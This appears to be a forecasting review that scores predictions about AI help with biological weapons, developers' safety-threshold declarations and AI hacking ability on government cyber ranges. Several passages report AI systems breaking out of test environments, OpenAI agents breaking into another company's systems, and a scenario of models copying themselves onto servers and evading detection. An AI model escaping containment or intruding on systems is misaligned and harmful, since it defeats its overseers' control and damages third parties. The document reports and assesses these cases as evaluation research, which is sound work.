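*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) cited the same MIT experiment, so the two professors' warnings rested partly on the same evidence. Bengio wrote that deliberate harmful use was "already a possibility with present systems", a claim too weak to be wrong. He also wrote that AI would now put such abilities within reach of "a much broader swath of non-experts and malicious actors". The planning studies of 2023 models did not support that, although they were too small to exclude a modest effect. The dates he gave, from a few years to a couple of decades, were for human-level AI, not AI-assisted weapons.

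At another Senate hearing in September 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott testified that existing AI was "already capable of assisting non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). When a senator asked him about the risk minutes later, he said that RAND was still working out its size and that its experiment comparing teams with and without AI "is not done". RAND published the results in January 2024, and the teams with chatbots had done no better than those without. This does not strictly refute Alstott, since "assisting" could mean very little help, but he had stated as fact something RAND was still trying to find out.

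Other well-known warnings are too vague to score. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference in May 2023 that AI would "reasonably soon" be able to discover new kinds of biology that evil people could misuse. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, warned in a podcast that September that people might use AI to engineer more dangerous pathogens, but he didn't say when. Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI models' biological abilities were becoming significant. His statement was closer to an announcement than a forecast, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High for biology five days earlier.

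### Reassurances

The sceptics were no more willing to give dates. Most argued that the evidence was poor or that AI added little to what people could already find. Either claim could be right at the time and wrong a year later.

Alstott considered information one of the last barriers to a biological weapon. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, answered him at the September hearing. He argued that "the information barrier is already extremely low", so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial don't fit either view well. Many novices failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, even with the internet and a chatbot, so good information was harder to get than Murdick implied. But many who chose correctly still failed, so information was not the last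 barrier either. Murdick's advice about DNA screening remains sensible regardless.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in March 2024, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model does not help someone who already has a search engine and a library, and would not help with the much harder job of building a weapon. The first claim fairly summarized the studies available that month, except that GPT-4 had probably given the experts in OpenAI's study a small gain. It was out of date by 2025, when models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems. The second claim has held up longer, but nobody has tested it with the models of 2026.

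In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors asked how much risk AI models that anyone can download add to what people can already do with existing technology. They concluded, correctly, that there was too little research to tell. They were also right to ask about added risk, and the better studies since then have included a comparison group to measure it. But their conclusion was about the evidence, so it cannot be scored as a prediction that the danger was small.

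*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues published in December 2024, was closer to a reassurance. They reviewed research on chatbots that help people plan an attack and on specialised AI tools that help design new biological material. They found much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that current models did not pose an immediate risk. Less than six months later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The review was a reasonable assessment of the studies published in 2024, and it called for better research on future models. Citing it in late 2025 as proof of safety would go beyond its findings.

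Andrew Ng's best-known remarks on AI risk are about human extinction, though the prominent AI researcher and investor is often listed among sceptics of the risk from AI-assisted weapons. In December 2023 he described giving GPT-4 a pretend control for starting a nuclear war and trying to persuade the model to use it, which it refused to do. This tested one model's safeguards, so it can't be used to score forecasts about whether AI could help someone make a weapon.

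### Do the speakers' interests matter?

Ng made a more serious point to the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023. He said large AI companies benefit from fear because frightened governments may pass rules that burden smaller competitors and developers who give their models away. The *Washington Post*'s report of Amodei's hearing mentioned a related suspicion that exaggerating a technology's power helps to sell it.

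Amodei's testimony gives this argument some support. He wanted compulsory testing of new models before release, which a well-funded company can afford more easily than a small one. He told the senators that the open models released so far carried "relatively limited" risks, but that their development was on "a very dangerous path". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would have suited it. But he also wrote that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that this might be necessary, which investors would probably not want to hear.

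People who offer reassurance can also have a financial interest in doing so. LeCun's employer was giving away powerful models and stood to lose from the rules Amodei wanted. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had several authors who worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models. Ng invests in AI start-ups.

A forecaster's motive cannot make a forecast false, and in this small group it does not predict who was wrong. Bengio told the senators that academics without commercial ties were a good yardstick. Yet he and Alstott, who worked for a non-profit organisation, made less cautious claims about existing models than Amodei did. If commercial interest were the main source of exaggeration, Amodei's claims should have been the least cautious.

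A developer's interests do matter when nobody else can check its evidence. Outsiders could examine Amodei's growth rates, but they had to take his word for the findings of Anthropic's biology study. The same is true of a developer's declaration, which is a good reason to give more weight to trials run by other people. Later warnings from developers have the same weakness. In June 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz, 2026) reported that the three companies' leaders were warning Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to design and create. The leaders may well be right, but a company's repeated warning is not evidence that its first one came true.

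### Verdicts

A forecast can be rated too slow, on time or too fast only if it has a deadline. We judge other statements by whether the evidence supported them at the time and whether it still does. Words in quotation marks are exact, and the rest are summaries.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, March 2023 | US "currently unprepared" for AI-aided "design of advanced biological weapons" | None | Developer's declaration | OpenAI's flagship below Critical for biology in November 2026 | Cannot be scored |
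| Schmidt, May 2023 | AI will "reasonably soon" discover biology that people could misuse | None | Developer's declaration | As above | Cannot be scored |
| Amodei, July 2023, written | "Substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" without guardrails | July 2026 | Test score and declaration | Experts outscored; precautions taken in 2025 | On time |
| The same statement | The same | July 2026 | Measured uplift | Clear help for biologists, but no workable protocol | Open until April 2027 |
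| Newspaper version, July 2023 | Bioweapons within two years | July 2025 | Recorded misuse | No publicly known case | Too fast |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Abilities now within reach of a "much broader swath of non-experts" | None | Measured uplift | No significant effect in studies of 2023 models | Unsupported when made |
| Russell, July 2023 | AI can "generate or disseminate knowledge" about toxins and disease organisms | None | Test score | Experiments had produced such information | Supported, but not evidence of uplift |
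| Suleyman, September 2023 | People might use AI to engineer worse pathogens | None | Recorded misuse | No publicly known case | Cannot be scored |
| Alstott, September 2023 | AI "already capable of assisting" pandemic attacks | None | Measured uplift | RAND found no significant effect | Unsupported when made |
| Murdick, September 2023 | "Information barrier is already extremely low" | None | Measured uplift | Many novices in 2025 chose the wrong materials or method | Probably wrong about novices |
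| Ng, December 2023 | GPT-4 refused to start a pretend nuclear war | None | None that fits | A test of safeguards, not ability | Cannot be scored |
| Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, February 2024 | Too little research to measure the added risk of open models | None | Measured uplift | Few controlled studies existed | Supported when made |
| LeCun, March 2024 | Language models add nothing to a search engine and a library | None | Measured uplift | Large gains on computer-based tasks with 2025 models | Mostly supported when made, now out of date |
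| Peppin and colleagues, December 2024 | Current models pose no immediate risk | None | Measured uplift | Precautions within six months; no significant laboratory uplift in mid-2025 | Supported when made, does not cover later models |
| Altman, July 2025 | Models' biological abilities are becoming significant | None | Developer's declaration | OpenAI had just taken precautions | Supported, but by his own company |

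## Developers' statements that a safety threshold was near

AI developers also make forecasts in their safety documents, usually that a coming model may reach a capability threshold. These forecasts are easier to score than Senate testimony, because each refers to a written threshold and the developer later announces whether it has switched on the matching safeguards. In most cases, the developer switched them on within five months. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because the developer could often see the model it was forecasting and always decided the outcome itself.

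### From warning to declaration

In its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (24 February 2025), Anthropic wrote that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the CBRN threshold, but that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. On 19 March, it wrote in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that its models were "getting closer to crossing" the threshold. Both documents relied on the same biology tests, so they count as one warning. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

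In an interview published on 12 April 2024, The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, Amodei said he thought ASL-3 could easily arrive in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4, the next level, at any time from 2025 to 2028.

OpenAI gave its first comparable warning in biology a day after Anthropic's. In the system card for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats and would probably reach the High threshold soon. On 18 June 2025, it wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology, and on 17 July it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

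Cybersecurity followed a similar course. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and it says it first treated a model as High in February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* identifies that model as GPT-5.3 Codex, which specialises in programming, and reports that OpenAI extended the safeguards to a general-purpose model in March. GPT-6 Astra received a Critical rating six months later, as did GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

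The level of evidence for every entry in this table is the developer's declaration. Words in quotation marks are exact.

| Statement | Date | Deadline | Outcome | Time taken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: ASL-3 could easily come in 2024 or 2025 | 12 April 2024 | End of 2025 | ASL-3 switched on as a precaution | 13 months | On time |
| Anthropic: "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards" | 24 February 2025 | The next model | The same | 87 days | On time |
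| OpenAI: models will soon reach High in biology | 25 February 2025 | None | ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution | 142 days | Borne out, but undated |
| OpenAI: "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology" | 18 June 2025 | The next few models | The same | 29 days | On time |
| OpenAI: planning as though each new model could be High for cybersecurity | December 2025 | None | First model treated as High | About two months | Planning assumption, not scored |
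| OpenAI: "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra | 7 August 2026 | None | OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical | 25 days | Provisional finding, not scored |

The last entry is not a forecast, although it looks like one, because OpenAI had already tested Astra for several days and reached its conclusion the night before publishing.

### How Anthropic decided on ASL-3

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 during training, including some without safeguards. It reported the highest score from any version, and a second internal team then criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, decided which AI Safety Level (ASL) applied. The Opus 4 system card describes seven biology tests relevant to ASL-3.

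| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon | Uplift up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | Specialists' judgement | More risk at some stages, but critical errors remained |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
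| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Designing DNA orders that evade screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No design both worked and evaded screening |
| Four sets of questions about laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

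The results were mixed. On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level meant to show that a model had reached the threshold, although both virology scores reflect the best of five attempts. Opus 4 beat the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor. That test is also rather noisy, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 17 right answers in the February system card and 18 in the May card.

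The planning trial was the most awkward result, because the uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, yet Anthropic called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". There were good reasons not to treat the threshold as exact. The groups were small, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a written exercise translates to the real world. Several outside testers had also reported that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

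Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to make a positive case that a model was well below a threshold, which it could not do with results like these.

Anthropic would have needed much stronger evidence to conclude that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake, and the model still did poorly on other important parts of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters and was paying for longer studies to find out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has passed it. The company therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 while it continued testing, and reserved the right to go back to ASL-2.

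Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether these tests supported the decision. The tests supported taking a precaution, but would not have supported an announcement that Opus 4 could significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon.

### Did the forecast come true?

Anthropic forecast in February that its next model "may require ASL-3 safeguards". If that means the next model would have those safeguards at release, the forecast was right about Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, 22 May, and kept it under ASL-2.

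If the important word is "require", the forecast probably also came true. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, so its policy required the safeguards. Anthropic described the decision as voluntary, saying that the policy allows a higher standard "than we are sure is needed", but the policy's own rule should probably count for more than that description.

Many readers would have taken the forecast to mean that the next model would be able to help people make weapons. It is still unknown whether the forecast was right in that sense. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since it switched them on, and it commits in its current policy to maintain or strengthen them, but this does not show whether Opus 4 needed them.

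Traders on Manifold had the same difficulty. The two questions there about ASL-3 depend on when an AI system "qualifies" for it, which could refer to the model's ability or to its safeguards, so a trader could have predicted Anthropic's actions correctly and still lost money. Anthropic's policy did not resolve the ambiguity after October 2024, when the company redefined the AI Safety Levels as sets of safeguards. Before then, the term had also described models. Under the new definition, a company can protect an AI system to the ASL-3 standard, but strictly speaking the system itself cannot qualify as ASL-3.

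OpenAI's 2025 decision on ChatGPT agent is equally hard to score because it was also a precaution. The Critical rating for Astra, however, was an actual finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had been disclosed more recently. These were in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

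This is much stronger evidence than Anthropic had for Opus 4. It may still fall short on a strict reading, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI's announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not say whether Astra had met this condition or the alternative, which concerns new kinds of attack.

### Why these forecasts are weak evidence of foresight

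A developer that expects its next model to reach a threshold may already have tested an early version. OpenAI runs its safety tests while models are still in training, and it released ChatGPT agent 29 days after the June notice. Anthropic made its forecast 87 days before it released Opus 4, when work on the model was very probably under way. These statements are closer to short-term forecasts than to a survey expert's estimate for 2030.

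Outsiders could have made Anthropic's forecast too. The February system card reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 69.7% on one of the long virology tasks, where 80% would rule the threshold in, and had an uplift of about 2.1 times. Anyone who expected the next model to be somewhat better would have expected a close decision. A developer's forecast should therefore be compared with this simple extrapolation, and nothing in the published record suggests that Anthropic did better than it.

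A more serious problem is that a developer can make its own forecast come true. After the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided that its next flagship model would get stronger safeguards whether or not tests had shown a need for them. From then on, its forecast was partly a plan. If the company would have activated the ASL-3 safeguards whether or not Opus 4 had reached the threshold, then only the test results, and not the activation, are evidence of what Opus 4 could do.

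Another weakness of Amodei's forecast is that he was one of the two people who made the decision in May 2025. Nothing suggests that he timed the decision to fit a podcast remark, but the public documents could not show it if he had. He made a similar point about the industry in late 2024, when he said "I don't think you can trust these companies" to keep to voluntary plans on their own (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

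Developers can also change a threshold after someone has made a forecast about it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that ASL-3 meant something slightly different in May 2025 than it did in Amodei's April 2024 interview. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered ASL-3. The October 2024 revision called only for more testing and faster preparation in that case. But it made ASL-3 easier to trigger in another way, by requiring a positive case for safety, which Anthropic later could not make for Opus 4. Because these changes have opposite effects, it is hard to know whether ASL-3 would have been triggered earlier or later under the original rules.

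The thresholds for individual tests also changed. In February 2025, a Virology Capabilities Test result indicated danger only if the model performed at expert level in every branch of virology. By May, the model only had to match the experts' average. This change did not decide the outcome, because Anthropic no longer considered the test informative.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4 and needed to meet that standard. It amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but it made a forecast that the company would meet the standard slightly easier to fulfil.

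The February 2026 revision went much further. Earlier versions listed the safeguards for each level, but Anthropic had come to consider these lists "overly rigid" for future levels of ability. The new policy requires developers to argue that the risk is low, without fixing in advance which tests or safeguards would show this. It also redefined the threshold above CBRN-3. In 2025, Anthropic's main concern at that level was help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. The 2026 wording gives teams with moderate resources and expert support as its example, and requires the potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect 37 days after the February revision.

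Companies have good reasons to revise these policies. A company should stop using its tests once it learns how they fail, and Anthropic publishes every revision with a list of changes. Anyone scoring a forecast needs the version that was in force on the day of the forecast, and may have to mark the forecast void if nothing in the current version corresponds to it.

### Outside tests and the cost of declaring

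Developers also get outside help with testing. Deloitte, which graded the planning trial, also questioned Opus 4 for three days, and SecureBio helped design several of the tests. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, but shares only general results with the company. This outside work makes it harder for a developer to falsely claim that a model is dangerous, or to hide that it is. The developer still has a conflict of interest, because it chooses most of the testers, sets most of the pass marks and makes the decision.

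Anthropic's 2026 policy partly addresses this. It provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, who see its risk reports nearly unredacted and can disagree publicly. But this review is required only if the public version omits important information and the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model that could help make a biological weapon might not meet the second condition.

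Research that no developer controls is a better check on these statements. The Active Site trial's null result is some evidence that the models of mid-2025 were not far past the biology thresholds, if they had reached them at all, and it seems to support developers' use of the word "precaution". Outsiders can check claims about hacking more directly, by having a model try to break into a test network.

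The other reply is that declaring a threshold brings expense and delays, so a company would be foolish to do it for publicity. For ASL-3, Anthropic set up more than 100 security controls and added filters that increase its computing costs and sometimes block harmless questions. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It later delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and warned customers that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. Some of the delay came from a separate two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI imposed after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

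The cost is good evidence that the companies took their own warnings seriously. It is weaker evidence that the warnings were accurate, since a company can spend a lot of money on a danger it has misjudged. Anthropic had also done much of the work before it knew how Opus 4 would perform, so switching on ASL-3 in May accounted for only part of the total cost.

High costs also give a developer a reason to delay declaring that a model has reached a threshold. If companies tend to wait until the evidence is overwhelming, they will declare thresholds later than their models reach them, and correct forecasts scored against those declarations would look too early. Precautionary activation has the opposite effect, because a developer can declare a threshold before its model reaches it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

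Developers do not always say that a new model has reached a threshold. In June 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below Critical in biology, although it had trained the model specifically for biological research. For AI self-improvement, it relied on an earlier finding that GPT-5.5 was below High. If OpenAI declared thresholds mainly to advertise its products, it would probably have said that the model had reached both.

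### Warnings without a declaration

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one to give warning before a model can reach the level between rounds of testing. In the first half of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google wrote in the model card that later versions might reach the critical level within a few months. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model had reached neither the cyberattack nor the CBRN critical level.

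The cyberattack alert was too early as a forecast, but it may have worked as intended, because alerts that never came early would probably sometimes come too late. Google claimed only that a later model might reach the critical level, and a single miss is weak evidence against that claim. A long run of alerts without Google declaring that a model had reached a critical level would be better evidence that it had set its alert thresholds too low or its critical levels too high.

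OpenAI had a shorter wait. Its next major model for biology after the February 2025 warning was o3, which OpenAI still rated below High in June. The warning was at most slightly wrong, because deep research already ran on an early version of o3.

Claude Sonnet 4 is an example of how much discretion these decisions involve. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation. The company had also run the planning trial on an earlier and probably weaker version. Anthropic still ruled out the need for ASL-3, mainly because the model did clearly worse than Opus 4 and only modestly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That was reasonable, but a more cautious company could have used the same scores to justify the same precaution as for Opus 4.

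| Statement | Date | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the critical level for cyberattacks | First half of 2025 | A few months | Developer's declaration | Gemini 3 Pro still below it in November 2025 | Too fast, but heavily hedged |
| Amodei: ASL-4 at any time from 2025 to 2028 | 12 April 2024 | End of 2028 | Developer's declaration | The 2026 policy no longer defines the safeguards for ASL-4 | Open, and may become void |

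It may never be possible to score Amodei's ASL-4 forecast properly, because Anthropic has rewritten the thresholds a scorer could have used. In 2025 it had two beyond ASL-3, one for CBRN weapons and one for AI research, and it judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed neither. The nearest substitute in biology is the new threshold for help with novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That comes close to part of the new threshold's wording, but it does not establish the other part, that the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19. A scorer who wants to use this substitute should say so now, while the forecast still has two years to run.

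## Forecasts about AI hacking ability

Forecasts about hacking are easier to check than forecasts about biology, because a tester can usually find out within a day or two whether a model can break into a computer system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It has had to build harder tests several times because the old ones became too easy for newer models.

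### From beginners' exercises to whole networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a competitor finds and exploits a weakness in a program or website to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The Cybench tasks come from contests of this kind held for security professionals. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in early 2024. No model completed an expert-level task, which AISI says typically requires more than ten years' experience, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

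AI systems also began to find previously unknown software flaws. In August 2025, the finalists' automated systems in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 18 real flaws in open-source software, besides those the organisers had planted. Teams of engineers had built those systems around language models, whereas Mythos Preview worked far more independently. The *AI 2027 Update* by the forecasting company FutureSearch describes Anthropic's finding that the model had discovered thousands of serious unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old.

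Finding a flaw is only part of an attack on a company, which can take dozens of steps across many computers. To test the whole sequence, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The first range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

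| Reported | Model | Result on AISI's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts; did not finish Cooling Tower |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
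| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest range |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Beat Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Beat Zero Energy in all 12 runs |

The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts each at The Last Ones, so chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between their results about 18% of the time. The jump from there to Zero Energy is much harder to attribute to chance.

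### What Zero Energy measures

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's summary of its technical report, says the aim was to test whether a model could find and use a route into such a network by itself. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its one goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers, and AISI gave it no further help.

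*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI's cyber range had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models did original security research by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

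Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and that neither a person nor an AI system responded to signs of an attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off one group of Windows security features, which worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked recent security updates. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing computers.

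Those omissions all helped the attacker, but others may have hindered it. Zero Energy has no real users and no accumulated old software, both of which often give intruders a way in. It also lacks the cloud services that most organisations now depend on, and it is hard to tell whether that helped or hindered the attacker.

GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 runs, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were below about 78%. But every run was on the same network, Zero Energy, so the result is strong evidence that the model can beat that network and much weaker evidence about other hardened networks.

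### AI 2027's hacking forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about an imaginary company called OpenBrain and its increasingly capable models. Two passages give a date for the models' hacking ability.

In the first passage, set in late 2025, the training that teaches a model called Agent-1 to write programs and browse the web also makes it "a good hacker". "Good" is vague, but by the end of 2025 Anthropic's best model could solve about four in five Cybench tasks, so the forecast was on time. The scenario also seems to have been right about the cause. Anthropic's testers wrote that the hacking ability of Mythos Preview "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

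The second passage, set in January 2027, describes a model called Agent-2 that might be able to "hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection" and pursue its own goals from there if it escaped and wanted to survive. One public tally of the scenario's predictions treats Mythos Preview as equivalent to Agent-2 and counts it as about a year early, though the gap between April 2026 and January 2027 is nine months.

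The match is loose because finding unknown flaws is only one of the abilities Agent-2 would need. Mythos Preview also broke out of a restricted test environment when researchers told it to try, but FutureSearch, whose forecasters had contributed estimates to the *AI 2027* project, judged that the model had not reached Agent-2's level.

Whether the forecast was on time depends on which model a scorer accepts as fulfilling it. The forecast looked 21 months ahead, and the usual margin of a quarter of that period is about five months, so any date from August 2026 to June 2027 counts as on time. Mythos Preview would make the forecast too slow, while GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, would make it on time. On a strict reading, the forecast is still open, because nobody has publicly shown a model breaking into servers, copying itself onto them and staying hidden. OpenAI's models did break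 into another company's systems in July, as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported. "A year early" fairly describes how surprising Mythos was, but it is a generous reading of the scenario.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* projects a "hacking horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would take. It also projects Cybench scores for the best model inside any company, with ten tries at each task and a cost no higher than a human's. Outsiders will struggle to score either projection because companies seldom publish results for models they keep to themselves, and AISI times its tasks against individual experts, not teams of five. Several of the forecasts drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, so nobody can score those professionals separately.

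### Forecasts after Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, estimated that competitors could develop abilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview's within six to eighteen months. The range began in October, so with a margin of six weeks (a quarter of six months), the forecast was too slow if a rival reached that level before late August. GPT-5.5 had done so by May. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company and did slightly better than Mythos Preview on isolated expert-level tasks.

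The best defence of Graham's estimate is that GPT-5.5 was not quite as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. If "similar" means fully equal, the first rival to match Mythos Preview may have been GPT-6 Astra in September, just inside the margin. But people who heard the estimate in April probably expected Anthropic's lead on tests like AISI's to last longer than a few weeks.

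AISI was surprised too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". He wrote this after the event and didn't say how much longer, so it can't be scored as a forecast. The remark is still informative because few people outside the AI companies have tested more models, and his staff had designed the range to be difficult for models.

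Extending the trend would not have worked either. AISI estimates the length of hacking task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far better than either rate implied.

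By a rough calculation, both rates fall well short of Mythos Preview's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Doubling every eight months from there would have given about 28 minutes by the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, six months and a week later, and doubling every 4.7 months would have given about 40. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it was released, but even starting from one hour, the faster rate gives only two and a half hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks in AISI's set that AISI estimates at eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt.

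AISI presented its trend as a description of the past, not a prediction, and warned that six long tasks are too few to measure the newest models properly. Still, the trend was the obvious baseline for any forecaster in early 2026, and models improved faster than it implied.

### Sceptics in the security industry

Airbus Protect (2026), a security firm, responded to Mythos Preview that May by predicting a "sobering reality check" after the enthusiasm. It wrote that AISI's data suggested "a more complex and expensive phase of the same old arms race". The prediction has no deadline and would fit almost any outcome, since an arms race can continue while one side gets much better weapons. The firm also described the Mythos models as engineered specifically for advanced cybersecurity work, which contradicts Anthropic's account of where the ability came from. This matters for forecasting because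 developers can choose to withhold hacking skill if it needs special training, but every strong general model will have some if it comes with skill at programming.

A more definite sceptical claim is that AI will for a long time be useful to human hackers but unable to run an attack itself. Test results contradicted this claim for weakly defended networks in April 2026 and for at least one hardened network by December, since the models had no human help in either test. The claim could still hold for attacks on companies with alert security teams.

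| Statement | Date | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: training will "also make it a good hacker" | April 2025 | Late 2025 | Test score | Anthropic's best model solved about 80% of Cybench | On time, but vague |
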